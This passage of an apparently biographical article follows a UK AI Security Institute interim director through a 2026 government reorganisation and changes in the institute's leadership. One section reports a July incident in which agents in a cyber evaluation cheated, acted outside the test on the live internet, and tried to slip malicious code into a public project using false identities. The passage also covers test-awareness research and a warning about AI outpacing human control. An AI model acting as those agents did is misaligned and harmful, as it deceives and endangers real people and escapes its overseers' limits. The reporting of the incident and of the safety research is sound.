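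The study's size makes it good evidence that the danger is real, but people who change their opinions do not necessarily change their votes. The result alone also does not show that chatbots persuade people because they seem human. The newspaper connected the study to Beaumont's fear, and it is not known whether he would have done so himself.

AISI also did research more closely related to mimicry. In September 2024, a year before Beaumont arrived, it published a study of whether people wanted AI to be more human-like. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask. The tests cover five languages, in text and speech.

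### Subjects Beaumont has not addressed

Beaumont is not known to have said publicly whether the law should force AI companies to submit to testing. His support for sandboxes and small trials is compatible with either answer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament on 28 April that the government still wanted most AI regulated at the point of use. As a civil servant, Beaumont could not easily have contradicted a minister in public, so his silence reveals little about his opinion.

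Beaumont has not publicly predicted when AI might match or surpass people across most kinds of work, or put a probability on a catastrophe caused by AI. His October remarks about false certainty suggest that he would be reluctant to do either. AISI went further on timing in December 2025, when it said progress could plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence "in the coming years".

There is no known record of Beaumont giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the future of work, but the request was not confirmed until September. By then the committee was writing to a new director, Henry de Zoete.

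## The move to the Cabinet Office and the return to GCHQ, July to November 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, promising major reform (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Two days later the government announced that it would break up DSIT, AISI's parent department. Beaumont had been interim director for about ten months, and AISI had been advertising for a permanent director since early June.

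### The end of DSIT

The government argued that technology and innovation were not separate sectors of the economy, so other departments should take over DSIT's work. Under the plan in its *Machinery of Government changes*, science went to an enlarged business department, and online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, took on AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and AISI.

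Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combined No 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The office was to include a new AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, became the taskforce's chair. He had left his job as science minister the week before, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*.

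On 22 July the government said that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet instead. The two offices overlap, so this may be only a difference in wording.

Accounts also differed on who would lead the taskforce. The government said on 24 July that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would lead it. On 10 August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Oliver Ilott, Beaumont's predecessor at AISI and very probably his manager. Narayan was presumably the political lead and Ilott the official who ran the unit.

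The reorganisation removed the top of Beaumont's old reporting line, because DSIT's secretary of state and permanent secretary no longer had a department. Narayan kept responsibility for AI and began attending Cabinet. The taskforce reported to him and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant. Vallance reported directly to the prime minister.

It is less clear whom AISI's director reported to. The government announced the institute's move and the taskforce's creation separately, and did not make either body part of the other. Ilott may have continued to oversee AISI from his new post, but no source confirms it. If he did, Beaumont kept the same immediate manager, while almost everyone above Ilott changed.

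The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, at least formally, and placed it beside a taskforce whose stated remit was to transform public services and unlock growth. AISI worked mainly on risk, and the July announcements contained little about how the government would settle disagreements between the institute and the taskforce.

The government did not give a date for the transfer. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still described AISI as part of DSIT on 6 August, which may have been correct if the transfer took some weeks. AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT on 30 November, which was certainly out of date by then.

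### The incident of 28 July

On 21 July AISI reported that it had found AI models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A week later it discovered that agents in one of those evaluations had also acted against real people and organisations.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The agents were supposed to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, but some had been taking unauthorised action on the live internet since 25 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). They also stopped related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

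AISI had run the challenge 122 times, using seven models, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore broke the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used material it had left online, so the runs were not independent.

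In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It could detect odd traffic afterwards but could not monitor the test as it ran. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge within the rules.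 These errors were only part of the explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

AISI could not establish when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. The Star had reported in May that AISI's research areas included a related problem, whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

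AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, a week after discovering it. By then it had notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and contacted other affected parties. It promised several changes:

- Staff would have to justify giving a model internet access, and finer network controls would limit what it could reach.
- New monitoring would watch evaluations as they ran and could block actions outside the test.
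- Staff would check that models could solve each task by the intended route.
- AISI would audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

It also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In October the AI Security Institute published an update on its security changes, acknowledging that work remained. It also published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

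Beaumont was very probably still in charge on 28 July. His successor held another government post until August, and AISI still called Beaumont its "outgoing" interim director when it announced the change later that month. He is not known to have commented on the incident. AISI named none of its officials in its account, and Dunton quoted only the institute's post, so it is unclear what part Beaumont played in the response or in the earlier decision to let models use the internet during cyber tests.

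No source connects the incident with Beaumont's departure. By 3 June, almost eight weeks before the alert, AISI had prepared the information pack for candidates to succeed him. Ilott had arranged to brief potential applicants on 9 June.

### Beaumont's departure

UKTN reported on 21 August that Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and former adviser to the prime minister, would be AISI's new director. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, became chief strategy officer. AISI thanked Beaumont, saying he had "guided AISI through rapid growth and strengthened its global standing".

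Employers usually thank people who leave, so such praise is weak evidence of how well Beaumont did. The claim about global standing at least fits the agreements with Australia and Germany that AISI announced in his last months. The growth is harder to measure because AISI's staff figures for 2026 are inconsistent.

AISI's original announcement has not been found. The institute did not post about the change on its blog between August and late October, although it had posted organisational news there before. The thanks that UKTN quoted may have come from social media or a statement to journalists.

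The exact handover date is also missing. De Zoete's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, gives August 2026 as the end of his previous government post, and a parliamentary committee addressed him as director on 7 September, so the handover probably happened in August or the first week of September. Since Beaumont had started in September 2025, he led AISI for ten to twelve months.

UKTN is the only known source for Beaumont's next job, which it described as "a previous position at GCHQ". It did not name the position. The obvious candidate is chief AI officer, the only GCHQ post he is publicly known to have held, but he could have returned to an earlier one. GCHQ has made no known announcement, and there is no public record of who did the chief AI officer's work while he was away.

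### De Zoete and Burnikell

De Zoete's career was far more public than Beaumont's, and much of it was political. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, and then digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). In 2018 he co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that switched customers to cheaper energy suppliers, and another company bought it the following year. He has since invested in more than a hundred start-ups.

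Unlike Beaumont, who had come to AISI from outside, de Zoete knew the institute from its beginnings. As Rishi Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, he led work on setting it up and on the Bletchley Park summit, and he was Britain's joint lead negotiator at the Seoul summit. In March 2026 he returned to government as a part-time adviser on AI and investment at DSIT, where his job was to attract investors and help British technology companies grow.

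The AI Security Institute's June advert for the job covered both national security and international work. Beaumont had spent years in national security, while de Zoete's official biography lists no post in an intelligence or security agency. Based on public information, de Zoete had more experience of international negotiation and of working for a prime minister.

De Zoete's investments in start-ups could create a conflict of interest, which Beaumont is not known to have had. AISI tests companies' products, and its chair had already had to give up related investments. De Zoete's biography does not name the start-ups, so it is unclear whether any of them have dealings with AISI.

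It is also unclear whether de Zoete got the job through the open competition. The timing makes this plausible, since AISI advertised the job in June and he was in post by early September. When he became an adviser in March, DSIT would not tell PublicTechnology whether it had advertised that role, but said the appointment complied with civil service rules.

Burnikell provided continuity because, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he had been at AISI since before it was an institute, although UKTN described him as joining from DSIT. He was head of safety at the 2023 taskforce that grew into AISI, and most recently deputy director of AISI's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. He had therefore probably worked closely with Beaumont.

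In June AISI had planned for a director and a chief research officer to lead it as equals. By November it was calling de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors", which suggests that they shared the leadership, although Burnikell's title was chief strategy officer. It is not publicly known whether AISI appointed a chief research officer.

### AISI under its new directors

De Zoete had just started when the Business and Trade Committee wrote to him on 7 September to complain about the handling of a meeting request it had made almost two months earlier. AISI had replied only that week, proposing a date when Parliament would be in recess for the party conferences. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy of the letter to Narayan.

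The delay began while Beaumont was in charge, although nobody has said who at AISI received the request. During those two months the institute lost its parent department, dealt with the incident and changed directors. Any of these could have slowed a reply, but the committee did not mention them, and if AISI gave an explanation, it is not public.

Jade Leung, another of Beaumont's senior colleagues, stepped back as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, citing personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her roles at AISI and the taskforce formally linked the two bodies, but the Cabinet Office did not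 describe the vice-chair's powers or name a new chief technology officer.

AISI still depended on companies for access to their models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, at some point after Burnham took office the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons.

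On 29 November the new directors wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI could advance beyond human control. At his request, AISI published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

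Beaumont had expressed a similar concern in his London talk earlier that year. His successors addressed their warning to the prime minister, who read from it to a parliamentary committee and used it to argue for an international agreement. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He gave AISI the new tasks of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offering its expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but the government did not specify AISI's share.

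Beaumont had no visible part in any of this. There is no known interview, talk or article by him since he left AISI, and his latest dated public comment is the one The Star published on 26 May.
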